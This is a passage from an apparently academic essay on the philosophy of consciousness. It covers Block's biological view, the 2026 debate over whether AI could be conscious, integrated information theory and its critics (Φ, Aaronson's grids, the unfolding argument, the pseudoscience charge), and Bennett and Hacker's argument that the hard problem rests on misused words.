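Block's more recent example is the experience of seeing something move. A visual area called MT+ contains cells that respond to different directions of motion. Damage to it can take away the experience of motion, and magnetic stimulation of it can make people see moving flashes that are not there. But MT+ can be weakly active without affecting what a person sees or guesses. Block suggests that the experience may require stronger activity, with signals that return to earlier visual areas (as in recurrent processing theory), and perhaps active connections with deeper parts of the brain, since nobody thinks that a piece of visual cortex would be conscious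 on its own.

At any level of detail, researchers can describe a brain process by its role, meaning what triggers it and what it causes, or by its biological basis, meaning the cells and chemistry that carry out the role. Things with the same role can have a different basis, as when a wine glass and a dry biscuit both break when dropped, but for different physical reasons. Levine's aliens with hydraulic valves could be in pain if pain is a role, but not if it is the biological basis. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in the 1960s that the identity theory was implausible because an octopus can presumably be in pain without having a brain like ours. His argument assumes that the octopus's behaviour is a good guide to what it feels.

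Unlike workspace theorists, who identify experience with a functional role, Block identifies it with the biology. He points out that neurons turn electrical signals into chemical ones and back, and he thinks it would be foolish to assume that this makes no difference to consciousness.

Experiments on people cannot decide whether experience is a brain process or the role that process performs. When a volunteer sees a digit and reports it, her neurons are performing the role. When a mask stops her from seeing the digit, both the role and the neurons' activity change, so her experience correlates with both. Replacing her neurons with chips, as in Chalmers's thought experiment about the switch, would not help either, because her reports would stay the same.

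In 2002 Block called this the "harder problem" of consciousness. His example was Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*, imagined as working like a human being at the level of everyday psychology but having a completely different physical make-up. Block's point was that we lack both the evidence to say whether Data is conscious and any idea of what would count as a good reason for believing it either way. Finding the neural correlate of every human experience would not help.

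Papineau starts from the same fact about human data but suspects that phenomenal concepts are too vague to settle the matter. People acquired the concept of pain from their own pains, in which the role and the basis always occurred together, and nothing in how they use the concept determines which of the two it refers to. If so, there may be no fact about whether Data feels pain. Block thinks there is a fact but we have no way to discover it. On either view, neuroscientists could know everything about the human brain and still be unable to say what the identity implies for a being built differently.

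This matters for a dispute about artificial intelligence that began in 2026, when Anil Seth, Block and Giulio Tononi argued in *Nature* that AI running on silicon is unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes, and that researchers should assume by default that it is not. One of their reasons is that what a brain does cannot be separated from what it is made of. Seth argues at greater length in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our being alive. In *Could AI become conscious?*, the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell (2026) agrees that current systems are probably not conscious, but objects that the *Nature* article contains hardly any evidence that metabolism, or any other feature of living tissue, is what matters. Studying human beings seems unlikely to provide that evidence, since every human being who performs the functions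 is also alive.

The neuroscientist Steve Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, criticizes the article from the other side. He points out that it counts performing any function as intelligence, so nothing an AI system could do would ever count as evidence of consciousness. He thinks it is an empirical question whether functions such as monitoring one's own thinking require biological detail, and he suspects that the idea of a consciousness separate from function will be abandoned, as the idea of a life force was. Engineers may well find out whether silicon can perform all of these functions, but success would show that a machine has experiences only if experience is a functional role. An opponent who identifies experience with the biology could accept all of the engineers' results and still deny that the machine has experiences.

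## Integrated information theory and the attempt to start from experience

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who proposed integrated information theory (IIT) in 2004, starts with experience, whereas identity theorists start with the brain and look for the process that an experience might be. Tononi looks for features that every experience must have, then works out what a physical system would have to be like to match them.

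### From experience to causes and effects

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, set out the theory's current version. They begin with the claim that experience exists, which they think nobody can coherently doubt, because doubting is itself an experience. They then add five axioms, which they take to be true of every experience anyone could conceive of. Their example is someone who wakes from dreamless sleep and sees a white wall, a bed and her own body. Each axiom has a matching requirement on physical systems:

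| Axiom | In the bedroom | Requirement on the physical system |
|---|---|---|
| Experience exists for itself | The experience exists for her | Its parts affect one another, and not only things outside it |
| Experience is specific | The wall is a wall, and it is white | Its present state points to one particular past state and one particular future state |
| Experience is unified | She does not see the left side of the room separately from the right | It does this as a whole, so that cutting it in two makes a difference |
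| Experience is definite | It takes in the scene in front of her, but not the wall behind her head | It consists of one definite set of parts, the set that is hardest to divide |
| Experience has structure | The body is on the bed, and the bed is in the room | Smaller groups of its parts have causes and effects of their own, which overlap |

The step from the axioms to the requirements depends on the further assumption that to exist physically is to have causes and effects. The theory then identifies an experience with the whole pattern of causes and effects inside a system that meets the requirements. Its proponents call this pattern a cause-effect structure. The structure's shape is supposed to determine what the experience is like, and a number, Φ, is supposed to measure how much experience there is.

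### Cutting a system at its weakest point

The requirement of unity is the easiest to put into numbers. Take two units, A and B, each of which is either on or off. At every step A copies B's last state and B copies A's. If A is on and B is off, then at the next step A is certain to be off and B on. Now suppose that someone cuts the wire from B to A, so that A goes on or off at random. The probability of that next state falls from 1 to ½. Albantakis and colleagues measure the loss as

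loss = p × log₂(p / p_cut)

where p is the probability of the next state with the wires intact and p_cut is its probability after the cut. Here the loss is 1 bit. Cutting both wires lowers the probability to ¼, a loss of 2 bits. The full calculation also looks backwards, at how well the present state fixes the previous one, and takes the smaller of the two losses.

If there had never been a wire from B to A, a cut at that point would make no difference. A system is only as unified as its weakest point, so this one would score zero. So would any system with a part that affects the rest but cannot be affected by it.

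There are many ways to cut a larger system. To find the weakest point, Albantakis and colleagues divide the loss from each cut by the number of connections it severs. They pick the cut with the lowest result and report its total loss. For the two copying units, every cut loses 1 bit per connection. Ties go to the cut with the larger total loss, so the pair scores 2 bits.

This score is "small phi", and it determines which parts belong to a conscious system. In one network of three units, all three together score 0.13, two of them score 0.17, and one of those two on its own scores 0.06. The pair scores highest, so it is the conscious system, and the third unit is part of its surroundings despite being connected to it. Φ itself, or "big phi", is calculated afterwards as the sum of similar scores for all the smaller groups within that system and for the ways in which their causes and effects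 overlap.

### What the theory explains and predicts

Chalmers objects that accounts of the brain's structure and function always leave experience out. Tononi avoids having to add experience later by starting from it. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, describe this as addressing the hard problem backwards. They also say that IIT, unlike any other major theory, has an account of why the visual field seems spread out in space. In a grid of units wired to their neighbours, splitting a connected patch means cutting at least one wire, whereas no wires join two separate patches. So the connected patches contribute to the cause-effect structure, and they overlap in the same pattern as the spots a person can pick out in her visual field. A one-way chain of units gives a similar account of why time seems to flow.

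This might explain why an experience has one structure rather than another, but one can still ask why a grid's causes and effects should feel like anything. Albantakis and colleagues answer that the requirements are sufficient for consciousness because experience has no further essential features. That doesn't follow, because a complete list of the features that all poems share might also fit some texts that aren't poems. The identity between experience and cause-effect structure is therefore an extra claim, and like Smart's identity between sensations and brain processes, it has to be justified by what it explains.

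IIT explains some puzzling facts about the brain. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, has several times more neurons than the cerebral cortex but does not seem to contribute to consciousness. According to IIT, this is because its modules interact only weakly, so they form many small systems rather than one large one. In the theory, how units are connected matters far more than how many there are. Albantakis and colleagues calculated that six units have a Φ of 7.65 when connected in a one-way ring and 6,747 when connected in a dense lattice. They think that much of the back of the cortex resembles such a lattice, so they expect experience to depend mainly on that region rather than on the prefrontal areas that workspace theorists emphasise.

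The theory also has implications for machines. Albantakis and colleagues describe three circuits that might run a tollbooth, each of which counts eight coins and then opens the gate. All three have three units and step through eight internal states in the same order, but they differ in how the units affect one another. One circuit has a Φ of 21.01 and another 3.64. The third does not count as a single system, because one of its units sends signals to the other two and receives none back. By the same reasoning, an ordinary digital computer could do everything that a person does and experience nothing, or at least nothing like what a person experiences. *When philosophical nuance matters* points out that IIT still allows for consciousness in non-biological systems that have the right network structure. Silicon is therefore not an obstacle in itself, as it might be for Block.

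However, nobody has calculated Φ for a brain. Barrett and colleagues argue that nobody could, because the formula needs the probability of each next state given the present state alone. In the usual models of the brain, what happens next also depends on earlier states, so Φ has no defined value. Researchers have used related measures of brain complexity with patients, but Barrett and colleagues compare this to using gross domestic product as a stand-in for standard of living. The predictions about the cerebellum and the cortex therefore rest on an analogy with very small networks. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, defends such analogies by pointing out that a simple lattice model taught physicists a great deal about magnets, although physicists could check that model against measurements of real magnets.

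### Whether the axioms are self-evident

Albantakis and colleagues call the axioms irrefutable, but Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, wrote that it "remains open" whether an earlier set of axioms were valid, complete and independent of one another. Barrett and colleagues accept the axiom that experience is definite as a reasonable assumption but do not find it obvious from introspection. While the driver watches the traffic light, it is hard to say whether the hum of her engine is part of her experience or just outside it.

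This axiom also has the odd consequence that a system can stop being conscious even if its own wiring stays the same. If someone strengthened the third unit's connections in the three-unit network until the trio scored higher than the pair, the pair would stop being a conscious system. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch has argued that this contradicts the axiom that experience exists for itself. Barrett and colleagues reply that that axiom means only that an experience does not depend on an outside observer's point of view, so it could still depend on its surroundings.

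The axiom of unity has a better defence. Albantakis and colleagues argue that anyone who tries to conceive of an experience that is not unified ends up conceiving of two unified experiences. They may be right, but perhaps only because of how we count experiences. Someone who tries to conceive of a married bachelor likewise ends up conceiving of a man who is not a bachelor. If unity is true by definition in this way, it is hard to see how it could show that a conscious brain must have a particular kind of wiring.

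People can accept every axiom and still reject the formula, as Hanson and Walker (2019) point out in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*. Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues (2025) add in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* that both the axioms and the formula have changed between versions of the theory.

The score for the two copying units depends heavily on details of the formula. If one wire becomes very slightly unreliable, the tie is broken, the weakest cut is the one through that wire alone, and the score drops from 2 bits to about 1. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 849 sudden jumps of this kind in a search of 400 small random networks. At one jump that the paper examines closely, the cause-effect structure changed by only 0.02 per cent, so a jump in the score need not mean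 a jump in experience. But the observation that experience is unified does not seem to require a score that behaves like this.

Albantakis and colleagues describe the step from the axioms to the formula as an "inference to a good explanation" rather than a deduction. They argue that their measure of information is the only one with certain properties needed to meet the requirements. This is a reasonable way to build a theory, but the formula still needs evidence like any other hypothesis, however certain the axioms may be.

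### Aaronson's grids

In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that some very simple systems, such as a grid of logic gates each connected to its neighbours, have an enormous Φ. Adding gates could raise Φ without limit, even if every gate stayed inactive. If Φ is the amount of consciousness, a large enough idle grid would be more conscious than any human. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) note in *The Unfolding Argument* that Tononi agreed that Φ can grow without limit in such systems.

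Idle units contribute to Φ because it depends on what units could do as well as what they are doing. Albantakis and colleagues calculated a Φ of 10.79 for a five-unit network with a particular unit switched on, and a slightly higher value with it off. When they disabled the unit so that it could never switch on, Φ fell to 3.31. They infer that a silent neuron contributes to experience if it could have fired, but not if it was unable to. Researchers have begun to test this surprising prediction.

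Barrett and colleagues think the grids are a problem for Φ but not for the whole theory. An idle grid never changes state, so its experience would never change. According to IIT's account of space, the grid would experience only an empty expanse. They propose describing consciousness by several measures, such as average Φ over time, how much the contents vary and how complex they are. An idle grid would score high only on the first. This makes the conclusion much less absurd, but it means giving up the simple claim that Φ is the quantity of consciousness. Barrett and colleagues also admit that some people will still object to the grid having any experience at all.

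Albantakis responds that every general theory of consciousness implies that some very simple system is conscious. For example, two neurons connected to a tiny workspace would meet the conditions of workspace theory. She thinks it would be unscientific to add a minimum size just to avoid this result. That seems fair, but a tiny workspace with a tiny amount of experience is easier to accept than an idle grid that scores higher than any person. Nobody has ever been able to check whether a grid is conscious, so intuitions about grids are weak evidence against the theory, and grids cannot provide evidence for it either.

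### Unfolding a loop

Doerig and colleagues object to IIT on different grounds. Suppose that an experimenter sets the two copying units to some starting state, lets them run for three steps and reads off the result. There are four possible starting states:

| Start (A, B) | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | off, off | off, off | off, off |
| on, off | off, on | on, off | off, on |
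| off, on | on, off | off, on | on, off |
| on, on | on, on | on, on | on, on |

Now suppose she builds a second circuit from eight units, in four layers of two. She sets the first layer by hand. In each later layer, the first unit copies the second unit of the layer before, and the second unit copies the first. The same table describes this circuit, with layers instead of steps, so both circuits give the same output for every input. But signals in the layered circuit only run forwards, so blocking signals from later layers to earlier ones changes nothing, and small phi is zero. The original pair scores 2 bits. To match the pair for a fourth step, the experimenter would have to add a fifth layer, so the copy works only for a fixed length of time.

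The same method, called unfolding, works for much larger networks. He and colleagues built a looped network of four noisy units with a score of 0.28 bits and a feedforward chain with a score of zero. No test of inputs and outputs at the chosen delay could distinguish the two. They also proved that, for any delay, every looped network of the kind they studied has a feedforward counterpart that such tests cannot distinguish from it.

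Doerig and colleagues imagine surgeons replacing the part of a patient's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant. The implant sends the rest of her brain exactly the signals it used to get, so she still says she enjoys the sound of drizzle. If she still hears, feedback is not necessary for hearing, and IIT is false. If she no longer hears, nothing she says or does could reveal it. In that case, they conclude, the theory is outside science.

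An experimenter could easily tell which kind of circuit she had. He and colleagues calculated that recording from one unit inside their network would give odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. But this would not show which circuit is conscious. Doerig and colleagues argue that brain recordings cannot settle that in advance, because the connection between the brain and consciousness is what the experiments are supposed to discover.

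Some critics reply that unfolding is impractical. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* argues that a feedforward copy of a human brain might need more than astronomical resources to match even a few hundred milliseconds of activity, and would tend to go wrong if disturbed. But the unfolding argument requires only that such copies be possible. Hanson and Walker also showed that the copy need not always be bigger, because some looped systems have feedforward copies with exactly as many internal states. The third coin-counting circuit is an example.

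Proponents of IIT had already accepted that such twins are possible. *Consciousness* (2014), an early version of Tononi and Koch's article, says that a feedforward system that behaved just like a human being would be a "perfect" zombie. Albantakis thinks researchers should test the theory on healthy adults, who know from their own case that experience lies behind their reports. If the theory passes, researchers can use it to draw conclusions about systems whose reports they have no independent reason to trust.

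Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, reply that IIT undermines its own starting point, because its axioms rest on reports of experience, and we cannot trust such reports if the same ones can occur without experience. A feedforward twin of Tononi would write down the same five axioms with the same confidence. This resembles the debunking argument that illusionists use against Chalmers, and IIT's proponents can give a similar answer. A perfect forgery of a signature is no reason to doubt that the owner signed the original. Similarly, Tononi's experience may be part of what led him to write the axioms, even if something else could have led his twin to write the same ones.

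The unfolding argument weakens IIT's claims about machines more than its claims about people. *Falsification and consciousness* (Kleiner and Hoel, 2020) describes a test in which a mismatch between a theory's prediction and a volunteer's report counts against the theory, as when the theory implies that she is seeing a dog and she reports a cat. IIT could fail such a test in human beings, but no report could show whether a feedforward twin has experiences. Functionalists face the same problem. Doerig and colleagues exempt workspace theory from their argument because a feedforward network could broadcast information too. This shows that workspace theory implies the same thing about both twins, but not that what it implies is correct.

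### The charge of pseudoscience

In June 2023, researchers presented the first results of an experiment comparing IIT with workspace theory to over 600 people in a New York theatre. The journalist Per Snaprud recounts in *Scientists Portrayed as Mass Murderers* how this angered some of their colleagues. Megan Peters, a cognitive scientist, thought the experiment had never seriously challenged IIT's central claims, yet reporters were calling the theory "leading" and "well-established". That September, 124 academics, including Peters and Dennett, signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. Chalmers, who does not hold the theory, thought it had many problems but compared calling it pseudoscience to "dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute". A few weeks later, a neurobiologist examining a doctoral student in Tel Aviv began by asking why they were talking about consciousness at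 all, since it was pseudoscience.

In March 2025, Klincewicz and colleagues defended the charge in *Nature Neuroscience* on behalf of the signatories, arguing that nobody can test IIT's core claims even in principle. Calculating Φ for a person would require considering every component of the brain at every scale, from quantum events to whole regions and from nanoseconds to days. They also argued that calling an idle grid conscious, when its consciousness has no observable consequences, is no different from saying that it has a soul. They did not object to the research on brain complexity that IIT has inspired, but thought it neither tests nor supports the core claims.

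Tononi and his colleagues replied in the same journal that the original letter "had much fervor and little fact" (The New York Times, 2025). In *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) critically assessed the charge and tried to draw positive lessons from the quarrel.

The difficulty of calculating Φ does not by itself make the theory unscientific. Nobody can calculate the path of every molecule in a gas, but physicists can test their theory of gases by measuring pressure and temperature. A more serious problem is that Φ has no defined value for a brain, so researchers cannot derive predictions about people from the formula itself. A revision of the mathematics might fix this, though Barrett and colleagues are agnostic about whether one is possible.

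The claim that experience is a cause-effect structure would remain untestable in systems whose reports nobody can check. It belongs to metaphysics, the part of philosophy concerned with what things fundamentally are. The same is true of Smart's claim that sensations are brain processes, and of the functionalist claim that anything that performs the right functions is conscious. Some researchers therefore distinguish strong IIT, which includes the theory's identity claim, from weak IIT, which is only a search for measures that correlate with consciousness in particular circumstances. One could divide most theories of consciousness in the same way. If an untestable claim about what experience is were enough to make a theory pseudoscience, many of the signatories' own theories would be pseudoscience too. IIT is unusual mainly because it states its claim as an equation, which can make it seem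 that a measurement would settle whether the claim is true.

Klincewicz and colleagues also worry that the theory could influence decisions about unresponsive patients, abortion and artificial intelligence. Before using a measure of brain complexity on unresponsive patients, doctors can check it against people who can say whether they were conscious, whatever theory inspired it. There is no such check for the claim that a computer that behaves just like a person experiences nothing.

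## The view that the question rests on a confusion about words

Chalmers, the identity theorists and Tononi each offer a different theory of how experience relates to the brain. The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker think no theory is needed, because the hard problem comes from misusing words. They made their case in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), which draws heavily on Ludwig Wittgenstein's work on language. Dennett and Searle, two of the book's main targets, replied at a meeting of philosophers in New York, and Bennett and Hacker answered them in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006).

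### Sense before truth

Bennett and Hacker start from the principle that a sentence must make sense before it can be true or false. "Gold is lighter than water" is false, as anyone can show by dropping gold into water. "Seven is heavier than five" is not false in the same way, because nobody has said what it would mean for a number to have a weight. They think neuroscientists often write sentences of the second kind without noticing. If so, no experiment could show that those sentences are true, and the sentences cannot explain anything.

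On this view, scientists find out what is true, and philosophers clarify the concepts scientists use. Hacker says in an interview that philosophers gain knowledge of the "structure of our conceptual scheme" and not of the world (*Peter Hacker tells James Garvey that neuroscientists are talking nonsense*).

Quine, who denied that anyone can fully separate meaning from fact, would reject this division between questions of meaning and questions of fact. Bennett and Hacker reply that the success of zoology does nothing to confirm that vixens are female. They are surely right about vixens, but "conscious" may be less clearly defined. In *Do Brains Think?*, Humphries sides with them against Searle but still considers Quine's objection the most powerful one to their view.

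### The aeroplane and its engines

An aeroplane needs its engines to fly, but it is the whole aeroplane that flies. Bennett and Hacker think that, in the same way, a driver needs a working brain to see a red light and decide to stop, but it is the driver who sees and decides, not her brain. They use the term "mereological fallacy" for ascribing to a part of an animal what makes sense only of the whole animal (mereology is the study of parts and wholes). Aristotle had made a similar point, remarking that to call the soul angry is like saying that it weaves or builds.

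Their reason is that people say an animal sees based on what it does, such as moving closer to get a better view or leaping away from a predator. A brain cannot do these things. Similarly, it is the student, not his brain, who wakes up in a lecture and starts to follow it. An animal may be conscious without showing it, but Bennett and Hacker hold that we can sensibly call something conscious only if it is the kind of thing that could show it. Nothing would count as a chair behaving thoughtfully, so it makes no sense to say a chair is thinking.

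Bennett and Hacker criticise the neuroscientist J. Z. Young, who thought that brains store what people know, "just as knowledge and information can be recorded in books or computers". A book contains information because it consists of sentences that people can read. If the book is in code, people must have agreed on the code, and nobody has agreed on one with neurons. Scientists can work out a brain's history from its features, as they can work out a tree's age from its rings, but Bennett and Hacker deny that this makes the brain or the tree a record in the sense that a book is.

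They trace such mistakes to Descartes. Sherrington, the physiologist who could not see how sunlight led to the experience of a bright disc, was a dualist and thought an immaterial mind did the perceiving. Later neuroscientists gave up the immaterial mind, but many now say of the brain what dualists used to say of the mind.

If Bennett and Hacker are right, neuroscientists can carry on with most of their experiments. They can look for the neural conditions for being awake, or for having something catch one's attention. In *The Sad and Sorry History of Consciousness*, Hacker (2012) adds that we would like to know what sleep is for. But he thinks that the hard problem and the questions that usually come with it are "conceptual confusions masquerading as empirical questions", and that we get rid of them by reminding ourselves how we use words such as "conscious" and "feel". In an earlier paper,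 *Is There Anything it is Like to be a Bat?*, he wrote that the character of experience involves no mysteries "beyond empirical ignorance and conceptual mystification".

Bennett and Hacker also count the binding problem among the futile questions, which seems too harsh. The charge would be fair if Crick and Koch had been asking how the brain assembles a picture for itself to look at. But the driver responds to a single light that has both a colour and a position, and it is reasonable to ask how separate signals about the two guide one movement of her foot.

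### Whether a brain can behave like a person

Glock (2020), in *Minds, Brains, and Capacities*, defends the core of their case but thinks that "mereological fallacy" is a bad name for it. A fallacy is a faulty argument, and "her brain decided" is not an argument. Nor is the trouble really about parts and wholes. A hand is part of a person, and it can hurt, as Bennett and Hacker agree. They also deny that computers think, though a computer is not part of an animal. Glock calls the mistake a category mistake, which means applying a concept to something that is not even a candidate for it. He reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

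- It makes sense to ascribe a psychological state to something only if that thing could satisfy the criteria for being in the state.
- The criteria for psychological states are human behaviour, or behaviour that resembles it.
- Neither the brain nor any of its parts can behave in such a way.
- So it makes no sense to ascribe psychological states to the brain or its parts.

A criterion here is evidence that is part of a word's meaning. Groaning and clutching one's leg is a criterion of pain, because anyone who fully understands the word "pain" knows that this behaviour counts as evidence of it. A pattern on a brain scan is a different kind of evidence, because researchers can learn that it goes with pain only by scanning people they already have reason to think are in pain.

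Searle objects that all this confuses the evidence for pain with pain itself. Bennett and Hacker deny this, saying that an animal can be in pain without showing it and can behave as if in pain when it is not. Humphries gives the example of reciting the alphabet in one's head, which involves no behaviour at all. Glock adds that the first premise doesn't require anyone to be able to get the evidence, only to say what it would be. That makes the premise fairly plausible, but it also means the premise doesn't exclude much, because someone who thinks that brains decide can say that certain patterns of firing would count as evidence. So the argument depends mainly on the other two premises.

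Dennett rejects the third. He agrees that it is a mistake to ascribe full-blown beliefs or pains to a brain. But he thinks that, as a matter of empirical fact, parts of the brain do things "strikingly like guessing, deciding, believing, jumping to conclusions", and that this likeness justifies extending the words to them. A small child can sort of believe that her father is a doctor without really knowing what a doctor is. In the same way, Dennett says, part of a brain can sort of believe that there is an open door ahead. He wants to explain a person's intelligence by parts that do simpler versions of what the person does, then explain those parts by still simpler ones, until he reaches parts so simple that a mechanism could do their work.

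Bennett and Hacker answer that the child does some of what an adult believer does. She says "Daddy is a doctor" and points to his office, and if she sees the cat run under the sofa, she toddles over to look for it. No part of a brain does any of these things. They joke that a brain resembles an ocean at least as much as its processes resemble believing, since brains and oceans are both grey and wrinkled and have currents running through them.

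Glock presses Dennett to say what "sort of believes" means. If Dennett explains it with more psychological words, we still don't know what those mean when we apply them to a brain. If he means only that some process in the brain helps cause the person to believe something, his claim is clear, but "sort of believes" is just shorthand for it. I think Dennett can accept the second option without losing much, because his explanation works equally well without the shorthand.

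The same is true of the case that Bennett and Hacker use to show that such talk does harm. Surgeons sometimes cut the fibres that connect the two halves of the brain. If experimenters then show a picture only to the right half, the patient's left hand may respond to it while the patient gives a wrong account of why. Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga explained this by saying that the left half does not know what the right half saw, and makes up an interpretation. Bennett and Hacker say that this adds nothing to the fact that the fibres are cut and that the halves have different functions. The wording was misleading, but one can restate much of the explanation without ascribing knowledge to anything except the patient. Signals about the picture don't reach the areas that control speech, so the patient cannot mention it.

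### Figdor's fruit flies

The philosopher Carrie Figdor thinks no shorthand is involved. In *The Nonsense View* (2018), a chapter of her book *Pieces of Mind*, she argues that Bennett and Hacker's criticism "fails by their own standards". They hold that the rules for using a word determine its meaning. Figdor replies that the rules for psychological words have changed, because scientists now partly rely on mathematical models to decide when the words apply.

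García Rodríguez (2020), in *Cognition beyond the human domain*, describes two of Figdor's examples. Psychologists model a human decision as the gradual accumulation of evidence, and researchers have used the same equations to compare how quickly and accurately normal and mutant fruit flies choose. A model of how animals learn to expect things also fits the activity of certain neurons. Figdor concludes that flies decide and neurons anticipate in the same literal sense that people do.

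These examples are awkward for Bennett and Hacker, who allow scientists to extend words by analogy when the result is a fruitful theory. Physicists, for example, borrowed "current" from the flow of water and arrived at precise laws of electricity. Bennett and Hacker complained that talk of brains believing things had led to nothing comparable. Figdor's models are at least a start, although Glock says that researchers still disagree about how accurate they are and how to interpret them. Figdor also reports that neuroscientists who know of the criticism don't endorse it, while Glock says that many cognitive and life scientists do. How many scientists agree matters more here than it usually would, because Bennett and Hacker themselves hold that meaning depends on what a community of speakers accepts.

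But Figdor needs more than equations that fit. The same equation describes a weight bouncing on a spring and a current in a simple circuit, but that doesn't mean the circuit bounces. García Rodríguez points out that the fly experimenters assumed that flies make decisions and tested only whether the mutation affected them. So at most Figdor has shown that "the neuron anticipates" has a clear use in science and is therefore not nonsense. "Anticipates" could still have a different sense there than in "the driver anticipates".

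In a blog post, *The Technical View, and Summing Up*, Figdor challenges people who say this to draw the distinction without assuming what they are trying to prove. A dog seems to expect its dinner even though it cannot give its reasons, so it may not be enough to answer that the driver can give her reasons for expecting the light to change and a neuron cannot.

### Whether thinking happens in the head

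Searle defends the brain differently. It may be odd to say that a brain thinks, but we can still ask where thinking occurs. He says that consciousness occurs in the brain just as digestion occurs in the stomach and the rest of the digestive tract.

Bennett and Hacker reject the comparison. A surgeon who opens a stomach can see food being digested, but if she opens a skull, she sees only what goes on in the brain while someone thinks. They compare thinking to the strength of a steel girder. We can ask where the girder's crack is, but not where its strength is. A woman who decided to get married did so wherever she was at the time, perhaps in the library, and not "in the prefrontal lobes". Neuroscientists can find out which parts of the cortex play a causal role in her deciding, but Bennett and Hacker say that this doesn't show where she decided.

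This argument proves less than Bennett and Hacker think. People who ask where someone made a decision usually want to know where she was, so we tell them that. It does not follow that a neurologist who asks the same question about a process in the brain is talking nonsense. Bennett and Hacker have a better argument against Searle's further claim that a person is an embodied brain. They say that if this were literally true, a person would weigh three pounds and be seven inches tall.

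Searle also feared that their view could be disastrous for science, because nobody who held it could investigate how the brain causes visual experiences. They reply that scientists can still study the neural structures that an animal needs in order to see. But the usual definition of a neural correlate requires mechanisms that are sufficient for an experience, not just necessary. Humphries thinks that demanding sufficient causes begs the question, since a sufficient physical explanation would already reduce the mind to the brain. That doesn't seem to follow, because Chalmers, a dualist, accepts that brain processes are enough to bring about experiences, given the laws of nature.

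### Whose concept of consciousness

Keestra and Cowley (2011), in *Concepts*, doubt that "conscious" has a correct everyday use, something both sides have mostly assumed so far. They note that people disagree about what consciousness is when they argue about abortion, euthanasia and animal rights. They also cite a survey by Justin Sytsma in which many people were willing to say that computers calculate, although Bennett and Hacker had said that nothing can literally calculate without grasping concepts and following rules. The survey suggests that philosophers can be wrong about what ordinary speakers would say, though one survey about "calculate" doesn't tell us much about "conscious".

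Blindsight is a harder case for Bennett and Hacker. The patients deny seeing what they can reliably guess. Bennett and Hacker conclude that the usual criteria for sight conflict with one another here, so we can say neither that the patient sees the object nor that he doesn't. Keestra and Cowley prefer to keep using "sight" loosely. The differences between such a patient and someone with normal sight make him interesting and give researchers something to look for.

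Keestra and Cowley make the same complaint about pain. Bennett and Hacker hold that there is no difference between having a pain and feeling it. Yet people often say that something distracted them from a pain, as if the pain continued while they didn't feel it. Bennett and Hacker treat this as a "curious anomaly" in our language, while Keestra and Cowley treat it as a reason to study how attention and pain interact in the brain.

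Bennett and Hacker answer that they assumed only that we all know how to use "conscious", and that clarifying the concept requires nothing more. They also deny that pointing out a misuse restricts neuroscientists, any more than pointing out that there is no checkmate in draughts restricts draughts players. Neuroscientists may introduce any new concept they like, but if they changed what "perceive" means, they would no longer be finding the neural conditions of perceiving. P. F. Strawson had made the same objection to replacing everyday concepts with scientific ones.

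But knowing how to use a word in ordinary cases is not enough to decide unusual ones. We all know how to use "conscious" of a friend at breakfast, but that doesn't tell us what to say about a patient with blindsight. Bennett and Hacker can reply that there is no correct thing to say here. They may be right, but then the everyday concept is little help with the cases researchers most want to understand.

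Keestra and Cowley nevertheless agree that scientists should not apply psychological words to parts of the brain. They argue on empirical grounds that naming an area's function after any one ability is misleading, because the same area often takes part in several quite different abilities.

### Asking about the person instead of the brain

The mereological fallacy cannot be what creates the hard problem, because the problem can be stated without committing the fallacy. Suppose Bennett and Hacker are right about everything so far, and neuroscientists stop saying that brains see, decide or feel. When the driver burns her hand and it hurts, we can still ask why she, in that neural state, feels anything. This question ascribes the pain to her and only the firing of neurons to her brain. Chalmers could put his question this way, and Stevan Harnad puts the problem in much this way in *In response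 to Consciousness*, a reply to Searle. Harnad describes anxiety as just a feeling we have, and doubts that finding the brain activity that goes with it will ever lead to an explanation of it.

Hacker also argues against Nagel's phrase "something it is like". If you ask a Wimbledon champion what it was like to win, she may say that it was overwhelming, but not that it was *like* overwhelming. Hacker concludes that there is something it *was* for her to win, namely overwhelming, and that Nagel's "like" doesn't belong in the sentence. He adds that most experiences have no such quality. Seeing a lamp-post or the buttons on a shirt is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and feels like nothing in particular. The redness of an apple, on his view, is a quality of the apple and not of seeing it.

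Hacker also thinks that we cannot ask what it is like for a bat to be a bat. We can ask what it is like for a woman to be a soldier, he says, because men can be soldiers too and she could have done something else, but only a bat can be a bat. He calls these arguments watertight and challenges people who study consciousness to refute them or "retire from the field".

Someone blind from birth who wonders what it is like to see isn't asking whether seeing is pleasant. We can also ask what navigating by echoes is like for a bat, as opposed to a blind person who clicks her tongue, and this supplies the contrasts that Hacker wants. But we can do without the phrase "what it is like", and without any mention of lamp-posts. Bennett and Hacker themselves say that sensations have qualities such as burning, stinging and throbbing, so we can ask why the driver, in her present neural state, has a burning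 pain.

Bennett and Hacker would probably reply that this question has an ordinary answer. The heat damaged her skin, nerves carried signals to her brain, and people without working nerves of this kind do not feel such pains. Anyone who wants a further answer has to say what would count as one. But Levine does this in his comparison with heat. The answer would have to show why the firing of certain cells must hurt. Such an answer may be impossible, but a question can make sense without having an answer. To insist that the ordinary answer is complete, Bennett and Hacker would have to agree with the optimists that an account of the neural conditions leaves nothing to explain, and rules about the use of words don't establish that.

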